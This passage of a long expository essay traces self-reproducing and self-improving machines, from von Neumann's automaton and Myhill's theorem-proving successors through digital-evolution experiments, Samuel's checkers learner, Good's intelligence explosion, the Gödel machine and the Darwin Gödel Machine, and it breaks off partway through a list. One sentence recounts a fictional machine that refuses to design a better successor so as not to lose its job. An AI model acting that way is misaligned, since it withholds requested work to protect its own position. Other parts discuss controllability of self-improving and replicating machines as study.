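Burks wanted to exclude cases like this by requiring a self-reproducing automaton to be a Turing machine as well. McMullin recounts that in 1973 G. T. Herman designed cells that combined the same trivial kind of reproduction with the working head of a universal Turing machine, and these cells were still simpler than von Neumann's. Herman concluded that the existence of a self-reproducing universal computer-constructor is not in itself relevant to the problem of biological and machine self-reproduction. In 1984 Christopher Langton argued that Burks's requirement was too strong. He asked only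 that a machine copy its description and decode it in separate processes. Von Neumann's design meets this requirement, but so does a loop-shaped pattern that Langton designed, which McMullin considers clearly trivial (although he puts a question mark after "clearly").

These failures matter much less if self-reproduction was never the main aim. McMullin proposes that a solution to the problem of growing complexity would be a set of constructing machines, ranging from simple to very complex, with mutations connecting them all. He adds, "for good measure", that each machine must also be able to reproduce itself.

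Von Neumann's design provides such a set. If A, B and C stay fixed, each payload gives a different machine. Every one of these machines reproduces if it carries its own description, and a mutation in the payload's part of the description turns one machine into another. If, for simplicity, 100 binary digits describe the payload, every combination is buildable and each mutation flips one digit, the set contains about 10<sup>30</sup> machines. Each is one mutation away from 100 others, and at most 100 mutations lead from any machine to any other. If some mutations also lengthen the description, the set has no upper limit.

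But a path from the simplest machine to the most complex is also a path back. The network shows that mutation can reach complex machines from simple ones, but something else, such as Darwinian selection, has to make that likely. McMullin calls self-reproduction "necessary (not sufficient)" for such selection. It isn't sufficient because a machine that makes only exact copies produces a population with no differences to select among. It is necessary only where nothing else copies the successful variants, because then no later machine can build on the advantage of a machine that cannot reproduce. A computer program, by contrast, can hold a thousand designs in memory and duplicate the ones that score best.

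Other accounts are closer to McMullin's view. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* state that von Neumann was not trying to show how machines can reproduce themselves, despite what Burks's book implies. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* says he was asking how complicated machines could evolve from simple ones. He wanted machines that could survive some mutations and pass them on.

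The Illinois lecture supports this reading, since von Neumann raises the puzzle about complexity first and then introduces the self-reproducing machine to ease it. His 1952 manuscript, "The Theory of Automata: Construction, Reproduction, Homogeneity", fits Burks's reading better. In October of that year, von Neumann outlined three more chapters in a letter to Herman Goldstine, and according to Burks each was to present another model of self-reproduction. Burks also considered evolution. In his commentary on the manuscript, he noted that von Neumann had raised the problem of how efficient, complex and powerful automata can evolve from inefficient, simple and weak ones. A complete solution, Burks wrote, would give a probabilistic model of reproduction and evolution, but von Neumann never produced one.

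McMullin probably gives the better account of why von Neumann wanted a self-reproducing machine, and Burks probably gives the better account of what von Neumann then worked on. Their disagreement makes little difference to what von Neumann established. *From Idea to Reality* credits him with showing how machines could produce offspring capable of more complex tasks than their parents. Showing that this is possible doesn't imply that machines that reproduce will become more capable.

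### Myhill's machines with better offspring

The logician John Myhill gave a kind of mathematical answer to question (E) in "The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction" (1964), which Burks reprinted in *Essays on Cellular Automata* (1970). Myhill proved that a machine can build a successor better than itself, which can do the same, and so on indefinitely.

In results of this kind, "better" means able to prove more theorems. The gain comes from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that if a computer can list a consistent set of axioms, and the axioms are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then nobody can prove from those axioms that they are consistent.

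We can use this to construct a line of improving machines. Let T<sub>0</sub> be the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and for each n let

T<sub>n+1</sub> = T<sub>n</sub> + the statement "T<sub>n</sub> is consistent".

Machine M<sub>n</sub> alternates between printing the theorems of T<sub>n</sub> and building M<sub>n+1</sub>. Each machine can prove everything its parent can, plus at least one theorem that its parent will never prove.

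To build a variant of itself, a machine needs access to its own design, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton from this theorem by letting a machine build whatever its own description specifies. If the machine first makes a computable change to the description, its offspring has that change. The recursion theorem therefore provides a machine whose offspring lacks a working part as well as one whose offspring has an extra axiom, and Gödel's theorem is needed to show that the extra axiom is an improvement.

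The construction also answers the argument from factories. M<sub>0</sub> contains everything needed to build M<sub>1</sub> but is weaker at proving theorems, so a machine can contain the plans for a better machine without being able to do what that machine does.

The result assumes that the axioms in T<sub>0</sub> are true, or at least that they never lead to a contradiction as new statements are added. If they did, the machines would prove every statement, true or false, and no later machine could prove more. No machine in the line can establish that its own axioms are consistent. The measure also counts a theorem no matter how long the machine would need to prove it, even if that is longer than the age of the universe, so a later machine may be no faster at proving anything we want to know.

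The improvement comes from a rule for adding axioms that M<sub>0</sub> already contains, and M<sub>0</sub>'s descendants apply this rule without any mutation, selection or test of the results. The improvement doesn't require reproduction either, because a single machine could divide its time among T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on, and eventually prove every theorem that any of the descendants can prove.

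Even the endless sequence of improvements has a limit. A computer can list the combined axioms of all the T<sub>n</sub>, so Gödel's theorem applies to the whole collection. No machine in the sequence can prove that the collection is consistent.

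## What mutation and selection add to copying

Myhill's machines improve by applying a rule that their designer gave them. Organisms became more elaborate without a designer, and biologists explain this largely by mutation and natural selection. Von Neumann's machine can also mutate, and he worked out roughly what a mutation would do to it. But his design includes nothing that would make useful mutations spread.

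### Where a random change falls

Take the version of the machine that adds a payload, D, to the constructor, copier and control, and that carries a description of the whole:

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D).

Von Neumann described a machine that copies itself and also builds another object, D, such as a drill. He compared this machine to a gene, which reproduces itself and also causes particular enzymes to be produced. He defined a mutation as a random change to one element anywhere in the system, and its effect depends on which element changes.

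| Where the change falls | Effect on the machine itself | Effect on its offspring |
|---|---|---|
| The working A, B or C | It usually cannot finish a copy of itself | Usually there are none |
| The working D | Its payload behaves differently or fails | They have the original D |
| The description of A, B or C | None | They are usually sterile |
| The description of D | None | They have a changed payload, D′, and pass it on |

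Von Neumann did not discuss a change to the working payload, but the result follows from his design. If a drill loses its tip, the parent still builds its offspring from a description that specifies a whole drill. Offspring inherit only what has changed in the description. For a change to the description of D, the next round of construction is

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D′) → (A + B + C + D′) + φ(A + B + C + D′),

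leaving out the parent, which is still there afterwards. The copier duplicates the altered description as readily as it would the old one, so the grandchildren have D′ too. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* adds that the description keeps the instructions for reproducing separate from the instructions for everything else. A mutation in D's part of the tape therefore cannot damage the machine's ability to reproduce. A machine that reproduced by examining its own body would generally lack this protection.

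Most mutations still do harm. Suppose, as before, that A, B and C together have a million parts and D, the payload, has 50,000, and that the description gives equal space to each part. About 95 per cent of random changes to the description will then fall in the instructions for A, B or C. The other 5 per cent will affect the payload, and most of those will probably spoil it, because there are many more ways to break a drill than to improve one.

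The copier copies better drills and broken ones alike, and a later mutation can reverse an earlier one. So von Neumann's design produces heritable variation, but the variation doesn't tend in any particular direction.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the American evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, which *Darwinizing Gaia* refers to as "Lewontin's Recipe".

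1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, their internal workings or their behaviour.
2. These differences give them different rates of survival and reproduction in a given environment.
3. Offspring tend to inherit the differences that affect how well they survive and reproduce.

Machines with D and machines with D′ differ, and their offspring inherit the difference. The design doesn't determine whether that difference affects reproduction. Suppose that half the machines in the reservoir have a working drill and half have a broken one, and that drilling doesn't affect copying. Parts are unlimited, so both kinds double in every generation. After 50 generations there will be vastly more machines, and half will still have broken drills.

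*On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* describes a related dilemma about the first molecules that could evolve. If a molecule's own structure directs the copying, many mutations will disrupt the process. If the surroundings instead copy every molecule regardless of its structure, all the molecules reproduce equally well, other things being equal, and selection can't favor any of them.

### Why selection favours copying over usefulness

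Lewontin's second condition is only about survival and reproduction, so the more successful variants need not be better at anything else. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* lists the usual measures of a replicator's success: how fast and how accurately it copies itself, how many copies it makes, and how long it and its copies last.

A simple model shows how the fastest replicator wins. *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems* considers several kinds of molecule that reproduce by consuming the same food in a tank with a constant flow through it. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the amount of kind i, λ<sub>i</sub> its reproduction rate, s the amount of food and d the rate at which the flow washes molecules out. Then

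dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = sλ<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> − dx<sub>i</sub>.

Each kind increases while sλ<sub>i</sub> exceeds d. As the molecules multiply they use up food, so s falls, and the slowest kinds decline first. Eventually s settles at d divided by the largest λ, which is just enough food for the fastest kind to replace its losses. Every other kind is then lost faster than it reproduces. Reproduction rate is the only property of the molecules in the equation, so the ability to cure a disease, for example, would give a molecule no advantage.

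The same reasoning applies to payloads. Imagine a mining machine with a million parts for copying itself and another 100,000 in its drill. If the time to build a machine is proportional to the number of parts, a machine without a drill takes about 9 per cent less time to build, and so copies itself 10 per cent faster. Now suppose that a mutation deletes the drill from one machine's description, and that in each generation the variant leaves 1.1 copies for every copy that the original leaves. If the two kinds start out equally common, then after n generations the variant outnumbers the original by

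1.1<sup>n</sup> to 1.

If the variant and the original start in equal numbers, variants outnumber originals by about 2.6 to 1 after 10 generations and about 117 to 1 after 50. If the variant starts as one machine in a million, it takes about 145 generations to equal the originals in number. The mine's owner ends up with many machines that do hardly any mining, even though selection has worked as it should.

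The drill would survive if it helped with copying. Suppose it brings in metal that the machine needs for parts, and this raises the number of copies by 20 per cent. That more than offsets the drill's 10 per cent disadvantage, and after 50 generations the machines with drills outnumber those without by about 78 to 1. But selection will preserve drilling only for metals that the machines use. If the owner wants gold and the machines are made of iron, a mutation that stops them digging for gold will spread.

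Whether evolution makes machines more capable therefore depends on what determines how many copies each machine leaves. If useful work leads to more copies, selection will favor machines that do it. Otherwise, the ability to do that work is a disadvantage, because it uses resources that could go to copying.

### How many errors a line of machines can stand

Selection also needs copying to be fairly accurate. If a description has L symbols and the copier gets each one wrong with probability u, the chance of a faultless copy is

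Q = (1 − u)<sup>L</sup> ≈ e<sup>−uL</sup>.

With 10,000 symbols and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per symbol, each copy has one error on average, and Q, the fraction of copies with no errors, is about 0.37.

The German chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that copying errors limit how long a description selection can preserve. Suppose a machine with the original description makes σ times as many copies as a mutant does. Only a fraction Q of its copies are faultless, so the original persists among the mutants only if σQ is greater than 1. That requires the description's length, L, to be less than about (ln σ)/u, where u is the error rate per symbol. This limit is called the error threshold. The calculation assumes that every error is harmful and that no later mutation repairs it.

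| Symbols in the description | Faultless copies, at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 | Advantage the original needs over its mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 1.1 times as many copies |
| 10,000 | 37% | 2.7 times |
| 20,000 | 14% | 7.4 times |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | about 22,000 times |

Mutation supplies the variation that selection needs, but beyond the threshold it causes the population to lose the original description, even though selection still favours it. A line of machines can therefore grow more complex only if its copying becomes more accurate or if errors in the added symbols do little harm.

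Coreworld was an early simulation in which many programs ran in one shared memory. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Coreworld's designers tried starting it with a fairly complex self-replicating program. The program failed to take over, and mutations caused by the way it copied itself eventually drove it extinct. Very simple replicators of two instructions often did take over.

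### An RNA that lost most of its genes

In 1967, Sol Spiegelman and two colleagues at the University of Illinois reported a real case of payload loss. They worked with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA. They put the RNA in a test tube with building blocks and the enzyme that copies it, waited a few minutes, and moved a small sample to a fresh tube of enzyme and building blocks. They did this 74 times, shortening the wait as they went. The molecules that had left the most copies by the end of each wait made up most of the next sample.

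By the last transfer, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its original length. It copied faster than the virus's RNA had, but it could no longer infect bacteria. The missing genes make the virus's protein coat and part of the copying enzyme, both of which the virus needs in nature. In the tube, the experimenters supplied the enzyme and there were no bacteria to infect, so these genes were only extra length to copy.

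The evaluator was the transfer schedule, which favoured fast replication. The RNA improved a great deal by that measure but got worse by most others, and a virologist who saw only the final molecule would call it a badly damaged virus.

### Parasites in Tierra, logic in Avida

In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray ran a similar competition inside a computer. His system, Tierra, is a simulated computer whose memory holds a population of small programs. Ray wrote the first program, an "ancestor" of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Tierra introduces errors as the programs copy themselves and removes programs when the memory fills up. Ray set no task, and the evaluator is the shortage of memory and processor time.

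*More Recent Developments* describes how programs in Tierra evolved to copy themselves faster and more efficiently, some in as few as 22 instructions. Parasites also evolved, including one of 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* helps to explain how a program could lose so much. Tierra's operating system performs the functions of von Neumann's constructor and control, so a program amounts to φ(B + D), a description of a copier and any payload. The parasite had lost the copier too, so it did well while it had neighbours to exploit but could not have reproduced alone.

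Whether programs evolved to be shorter or longer depended on how Tierra allocated processor time. If every program got the same amount, shorter programs had an advantage because they needed fewer steps to copy themselves. Ray could remove this advantage by allocating time in proportion to length, or reverse it by making time increase faster than length.

Avida, a later system on similar lines, adds a reward for tasks other than copying. Programs that carry out certain calculations get extra processor time, which lets them make more copies. In 2003 the biologist Richard Lenski, with Charles Ofria and other colleagues, used Avida to study how a complex ability evolves. They chose EQU, a logical function that compares two strings of binary digits and marks where they match. Avida's programs have only one logical instruction, NAND, so they need at least five NAND operations to perform EQU.

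Fifty populations, each of 3,600 programs, started from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform no logic functions. Programs were rewarded for nine such functions, from simple ones that doubled a program's processing speed to EQU, which multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50 populations, EQU earned the same reward but the eight simpler functions earned nothing, and EQU did not evolve in any of them.

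The programs in both sets copied themselves, mutated and competed, so those processes cannot explain the difference. In the first set, a program that could perform a simpler function left more copies, and its descendants had working pieces of logic to build on. In the second set, a program that could almost perform EQU had no advantage over one that performed no logic. The evaluator in both sets was the list of rewards the researchers had written.

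### Does selection push towards complexity?

Avida gave larger rewards for harder tasks, so selection favored more complex programs. In 2008, Larry Yaeger and colleagues tested whether selection also increases complexity when nobody rewards it. They used Polyworld, a simulation in which creatures with small neural networks for brains move about, eat, fight and mate. They measured complexity from the pattern of activity in the creatures' brains.

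Complexity often rises over time even without selection. If a population starts out very simple, random change has more room to make it more complex than to make it simpler. To separate this drift from selection, Yaeger and colleagues compared ordinary runs with control runs in which births and deaths happened at the same times but the computer chose at random which individuals reproduced and which died.

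At first, brains became complex faster in the ordinary runs than in the control runs, so selection was driving complexity up. Later, complexity levelled off in the ordinary runs but kept rising in the control runs, where it eventually became higher. Apparently the creatures in the ordinary runs had found a way of life that worked well enough, and selection then removed variants that departed from it. Yaeger and colleagues concluded that selection drives the evolution of complexity, but not always upward.

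In Polyworld, selection depended on how well agents survived and mated. More complex brains helped for a while, then stopped. This weakens any argument that evolving machines must keep growing more complex, though it doesn't show that selection always stops favoring complexity at the same point. A world with harder problems might favor it for longer.

### Programs that began as random characters

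Ray and Lenski each started with a hand-written replicator, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without one. Their main experiment used about 131,000 programs, each a string of 64 random characters in an extremely simple programming language called BFF. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result, and cut it in half again. BFF programs can overwrite themselves and each other, so both halves could change during a run.

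The experiment had no explicit test of fitness. Limited space served as the evaluator, because a program that wrote itself over its partner took its partner's place in the population. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over within 16,000 rounds. Results were similar without background mutation, which suggested to the researchers that the replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

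Replicators did not appear in every language. The researchers also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest replicator they could write by hand in it took 60 characters, though a variant allowed one of 25. In both languages, a replicator often spread quickly once the researchers put one in, but none arose by itself, even after billions of program runs.

*Computational Life* reports in its abstract that "increasingly complex dynamics" emerge after replicators appear, but exact copying alone is enough to raise its measure of complexity. The measure compares how varied the characters are with how far a compression program can shrink the whole population, so it detects patterns that the separate characters do not explain. A population of random characters scores about zero. A population of exact copies of one string of 64 different characters scores nearly 6 bits per character,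 because the characters are still varied but the compressor needs to store the string only once. The measure is well suited to detecting a takeover by replicators, but a high score does not mean that the programs can do more.

Some of the same researchers have since revised the account of where the replicators come from. The 2024 study could detect a replicator only once it had spread. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) had a test for individual replicators, so they could count the programs they had to check before finding the first one.

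| Source of the programs | Programs checked, on average, before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in BFF | 5 million |
| Random characters, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random characters, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful data value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction between programs in BFF produced replicators faster than purely random sampling, but slower than random sampling with a better mix of characters. A person had to choose that mix, so the second comparison gives random sampling the benefit of some human knowledge. Even so, Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to search. Replicators still need it to spread, because they do so by overwriting other programs.

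### When solving problems earns more chances to copy

The programs in the 2024 experiments became good at copying, and nothing selected for any other skill. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task. They used 524,288 random 32-byte programs in machine code for the Z80, a real processor. They divided the programs among 32 niches and gave each niche its own polynomial to calculate. The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so a program needs a loop to calculate anything like a square.

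In each round, the computer tests a program on three inputs. A program that fails has a 30 per cent chance of being allowed to interact with another. One that passes has a chance of up to 100 per cent, which falls with the number of steps it took. Passing therefore gives a program up to about three times as many opportunities to interact, but the program must contain its own code for using them to copy itself.

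The first successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, using a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of niches with a solution fell, because they displaced programs that could do the calculations and they had no room for such code themselves. Later, they were replaced by a more compact replicator that used a single Z80 instruction to copy a whole block of memory. This instruction took only a few bytes to set up, which left the rest free. The number of niches with a solution then recovered and kept growing.

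In von Neumann's terms, the early replicators had no space for a payload, and the compact ones did. Mutations were less likely to break the compact replicators, so they also took over when the researchers removed the tasks, though more slowly. Selection for reliable copying therefore created the free space, and the polynomial test favoured programs that used it for calculation.

Having the right test was not enough for the harder polynomials. When the niches were isolated, the programs solved nothing beyond straight-line functions. Cicala and colleagues also gave single tasks to populations 32 times larger, and even awarded partial credit for nearly right answers. Across all these separate runs, the populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Programs did much better when about 5 per cent of their interactions were with partners drawn from the whole population.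 Solutions to easy polynomials could then spread into niches with harder ones and serve as starting points. This agrees with Lenski's result, although here the simpler solutions came from neighbouring populations.

Cicala and colleagues also tested whether the programs needed to copy themselves. In one version of the experiment, the computer overwrote one program with an exact copy of the other, so the programs did not need any copying code. Programs in this version solved more of the harder tasks. Programs that had to copy themselves reached the same solutions in a wider variety of ways, but the researchers say that this variety was not itself an advantage. The improvement depended on variation, a test and the copying of successful programs, but it did not require the programs to do the copying themselves.

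*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) replaced the polynomial test with an energy budget. Each program receives 24 units of energy per round and uses one for every instruction it runs. A program with more energy than its partner runs faster. Programs can also steal energy from their partners, but they keep only 80 per cent of what they take. Suppose copying uses 11 units and a theft takes 10. If neither program steals, each gains 13 units. If only one steals, it gains 21 and its partner 3. If both steal, each gains 11. A program therefore gains more by stealing, whether or not its partner steals.

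We might expect thieves to take over, as parasites flourished in Tierra. Instead, stealing stayed rare in all the versions that Jha and colleagues tried with equal energy for everyone. Theft drained the energy that both programs needed, which slowed them down and often prevented the thief from finishing its copy. Programs that did not steal built up reserves over many rounds and could sometimes overwrite a thief before it had finished. Energy was only a means to copying, and a program that gained energy but failed to copy itself left no descendants. (The programs that did not steal were hardly harmless, since they still reproduced by overwriting their neighbours.)

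These experiments involve short programs and simple tasks, and Cicala and colleagues note that the 32-byte limit restricts what their programs can evolve to do. *More Recent Developments* found in 2020 that no artificial system had come close to the open-ended evolution of living things. Such systems tend to produce a burst of novelty and then settle into a more or less stable state. The newer experiments show replication and problem-solving evolving together from random beginnings, but they do not yet show improvement that continues without limit.

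### Replicators designed so that they cannot evolve

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) discuss how to design replicators that are "inherently safe" because they cannot evolve out of their makers' control. Their starting point is that von Neumann included some features in his machine so that it could evolve, and that a machine that only has to copy itself does not need them.

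One such feature is universal construction, because a universal constructor will build a mutated version of itself as readily as the original. A safer machine could build only a narrow range of things, including itself.

The form of the description also affects how well a machine can evolve. Von Neumann recommended a list of steps for building the machine, like a recipe, rather than a list of its parts and their positions, like a blueprint. Recipes are better for evolution because mutations in them can have effects of very different sizes. A change to an early step may alter the whole machine, while a change to a late step may only adjust a detail. Freitas and Merkle suggest that a blueprint would be safer because it would make it harder for the machine to evolve.

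K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, observed that a small change is likely to stop a mechanical replicator from working, whereas organisms can often tolerate one. He concluded that a replicator built from tiny machines need not be able to evolve, and that making it evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

Brittleness makes successful mutations rare, but a large population gives rare events many chances to happen. A designer could guard against mutation more directly by ending each description with a 64-digit binary checksum, a number calculated from all the other symbols, and making the machine build nothing if the checksum is wrong. Only about one random change in 2<sup>64</sup>, or 18 billion billion, would go undetected. If the checker broke in one machine, that machine might build a mutant. But the mutant would normally have a working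 checker, because its description would still specify one, so it would not copy its own altered description. The mutant line could continue only if the description of the checker were damaged too.

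## How learning and design search improve a machine without reproduction

A replicator whose checksum blocks every mutation cannot evolve, but it may still be able to learn. A machine that never reproduces may also be able to learn. Evolution needs copying to preserve successful variants, but a machine with a memory can preserve them without making another machine.

### Changes, an evaluator and a memory

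Improvement needs a source of changes, an evaluator that separates good changes from bad ones, and a way to keep the changes that pass. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes self-improvement as a process in which a system obtains updates to itself and makes them permanent.

A mining machine can improve its drilling until no other drill speed works better if it can vary the speed, measure the result and remember what worked. If it never varies the speed, it will drill no better in its tenth year than in its first. If it varies the speed but can't measure the result, the speed changes without getting reliably better. If it can vary and measure but not remember, it has to find the best speed again every day. Self-replication could serve as the memory, as it does in evolution, but exact copying neither produces changes nor identifies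 which changes are good.

The evaluator is often the hardest of the three to provide. In the early 1980s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that stored its own rules of thumb as code it could rewrite and test. EURISKO made and stored the changes itself, but Ren and colleagues repeat a 1987 criticism that its success depended heavily on its user, who did much of the evaluating by interpreting the output and removing unproductive rules by hand.

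Language models have a similar weakness. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review systems in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, and find that most stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback on what is correct, the revised answers are often worse than the originals. They also discuss model collapse, in which models gradually lose variety as developers train each new one partly on text that earlier models produced. This process adds and keeps plenty of new material, but nothing filters out the errors.

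### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, gave an early demonstration of a machine improving by itself. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after only 8 or 10 hours of machine play.

The program looked at least three moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces and which had more freedom to move. The program then worked backwards, assuming that its opponent would choose the reply that was worst for the program, and played the move with the best outcome.

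Samuel tried two ways of learning. One was to store positions with their scores. If the program had scored a position by looking three moves ahead, and later reached that position at the end of another three-move search, the stored score in effect extended the search to six moves. After the program had saved about 53,000 positions, Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. It played good openings but had improved little in the middle of the game, and he estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to improve there.

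His other method changed the weights in the program's scoring formula, but the program had only the formula itself to check whether the scores were any good. Samuel relied on the fact that a rough formula gives better results when the program looks further ahead. The program compared the score it had first given a position with the score it reached by looking ahead from the next position in the game. If the later score was higher, the features that had counted in the program's favour had probably received too little weight, so the program increased their weight. It thus used the extra computation of looking ahead to improve the formula.

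Samuel had the program play as two opponents, Alpha and Beta, to decide which changes to keep. Alpha adjusted its formula during a game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to get Alpha out of what was probably a dead end. Alpha used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and replaced those that proved least useful.

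Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12. By the end, people who played against the program called it a better-than-average player, but Samuel found its learning erratic. He slowed the introduction of new features and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. As Samuel pointed out, the two series are hard to compare because Beta adopted Alpha's formula less often in the second, partly through a programming error, and an opponent that rarely improves is easier to beat. In his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported much better play but said the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

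Samuel supplied the list of features himself, because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent them. He also fixed the rule that having more pieces is good. He remarked that if he had reversed that rule, the same learning procedure would have made the program better and better at give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

Samuel's program became better at checkers, but its method of learning never changed. For that reason, Ren and colleagues classify it as an advanced learning system and not as a self-improving one. Yampolskiy's scale is less strict and would put it at the middle level, with other programs that tune their own settings.

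### Learning that offspring inherit, and learning that they lose

When Beta took over Alpha's formula, it got everything Alpha had learned. If Samuel had instead given Beta Alpha's starting formula, which weighted every feature equally, Beta would have gone back to playing like a beginner.

Von Neumann's machine reproduces in this second way, because its description specifies the parent as it was when newly built. Suppose a machine scores 62 out of 100 when new and gains five points from each year of practice. Each machine makes one offspring at the end of its first year and then wears out.

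| | Offspring built from the original description | Offspring copied with everything the parent has learned | One machine that lasts and never reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| End of year 1 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Start of year 2 | 62 | 67 | 67 |
| End of year 5 | 67 | 87 | 87 |

By the end of the fifth year, the line of machines that copies its learned state is 20 points ahead of the line that doesn't, but it does no better than the single machine that kept practising. Practice produced the gain, and copying kept it from being lost when each machine wore out. Von Neumann's machine could get the same benefit by writing what it learned back into its description, as he suggested in 1952, if it could work out what to write.

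Software makes this kind of inheritance easy because a program's learned state is usually in a file. If a thousand computers each needed ten hours of practice to learn checkers, they would need 10,000 hours in total. Instead, one computer could practise for ten hours and the others could copy its weights, which takes very little computation and makes them as good as the first.

A copy of a modern AI agent may lack some of what the agent has learned. Ren and colleagues divide such an agent into a foundation model (the large trained network) and a scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control program around it). Training changes the model slowly but lastingly, while changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo. If an agent has spent a month saving notes on how to do its job, a copy of the model alone won't include those notes.

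### Good's argument from design

Samuel's program adjusted a design that he had given it. In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good considered what would happen if a machine were better than people at producing new designs.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity.
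2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

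The first two steps establish that the machine is a better designer than any person. If people designed it, a better designer with similar time and resources should be able to improve on their work, unless their design was already close to the best possible or the next improvement is much harder to find. Step 4 also requires that the new machine and its successors be able to improve on themselves, and that the gains not shrink too quickly. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no argument about the size of the later gains.

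None of the steps involves self-copying. An ultraintelligent machine that could not reproduce could still send its designs to a factory. Perfect self-copying would not get a machine past step 2 if it could not design anything. Von Neumann's constructor can build a better machine if somebody gives it the description, and Good's machine could write that description.

The argument does not require a second machine. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

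Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Bowden was right that reproduction already supplies ordinary human intelligence easily. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. Making more human brains would not substitute for a machine that could design something better.

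In a passage quoted on organism.earth, Good judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument is about what would happen once such a machine existed, so the missed date does not refute it.

### Proof as the evaluator

Good did not explain how a machine would know that a new design was better. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave one answer in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help.

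The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its software and whatever it knows about its surroundings. The axioms also include a utility function, a formula chosen by the user that measures how well the machine is doing. Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) describes how a part called the proof searcher goes through possible pairs of a program and a proof until it finds a valid proof that letting the program rewrite the machine's software will increase utility. The machine then makes the change.

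The condition it has to prove is roughly

expected utility if it rewrites itself now > expected utility if it keeps searching.

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. A rewrite that brings a small gain but prevents a larger one therefore fails the test. This is why *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber's original report, claims that the machine cannot get stuck with a change that is good only in the short term. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

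Like von Neumann's machine, the Gödel machine contains a description of itself, but it uses the description to reason about the effects of changing itself rather than to build a copy. When it improves itself, it replaces its old software with the new version, so there is still only one machine.

Few useful changes come with a proof, however. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming assistant that receives a new tool for testing code. The tool seems helpful, but it may confuse the assistant if it was made for a different setup. Whether it helps depends on details of the assistant's training that nobody can write down as axioms. A Gödel machine would reject the tool unless it could find a proof, even if the tool was an improvement.

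An experiment by Lu shows that a learner can use what it has learned much sooner if it accepts a small risk of error. The learner questioned a teacher about a hidden rule and had to decide when it had learned enough to stop. One version stopped when a statistical test on new questions indicated that it would be wrong no more than 2 per cent of the time. Another stopped only when the answers so far logically determined the whole rule. When questions about some parts of the rule were rare, the statistical version stopped in 90.67 per cent of 600 trials and was wrong on average about a third of 1 per cent of the time. The stricter version stopped in 4.83 per cent. The two versions used different numbers of questions, so this was not an equal comparison.

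### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with tests. It improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. An agent's scaffold is software too, so an agent that is good at editing code may be good at editing its own scaffold.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a single simple agent that had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round of the process had five steps.

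1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and agents that have few offspring so far, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at a set of coding problems and proposes a feature that might help.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
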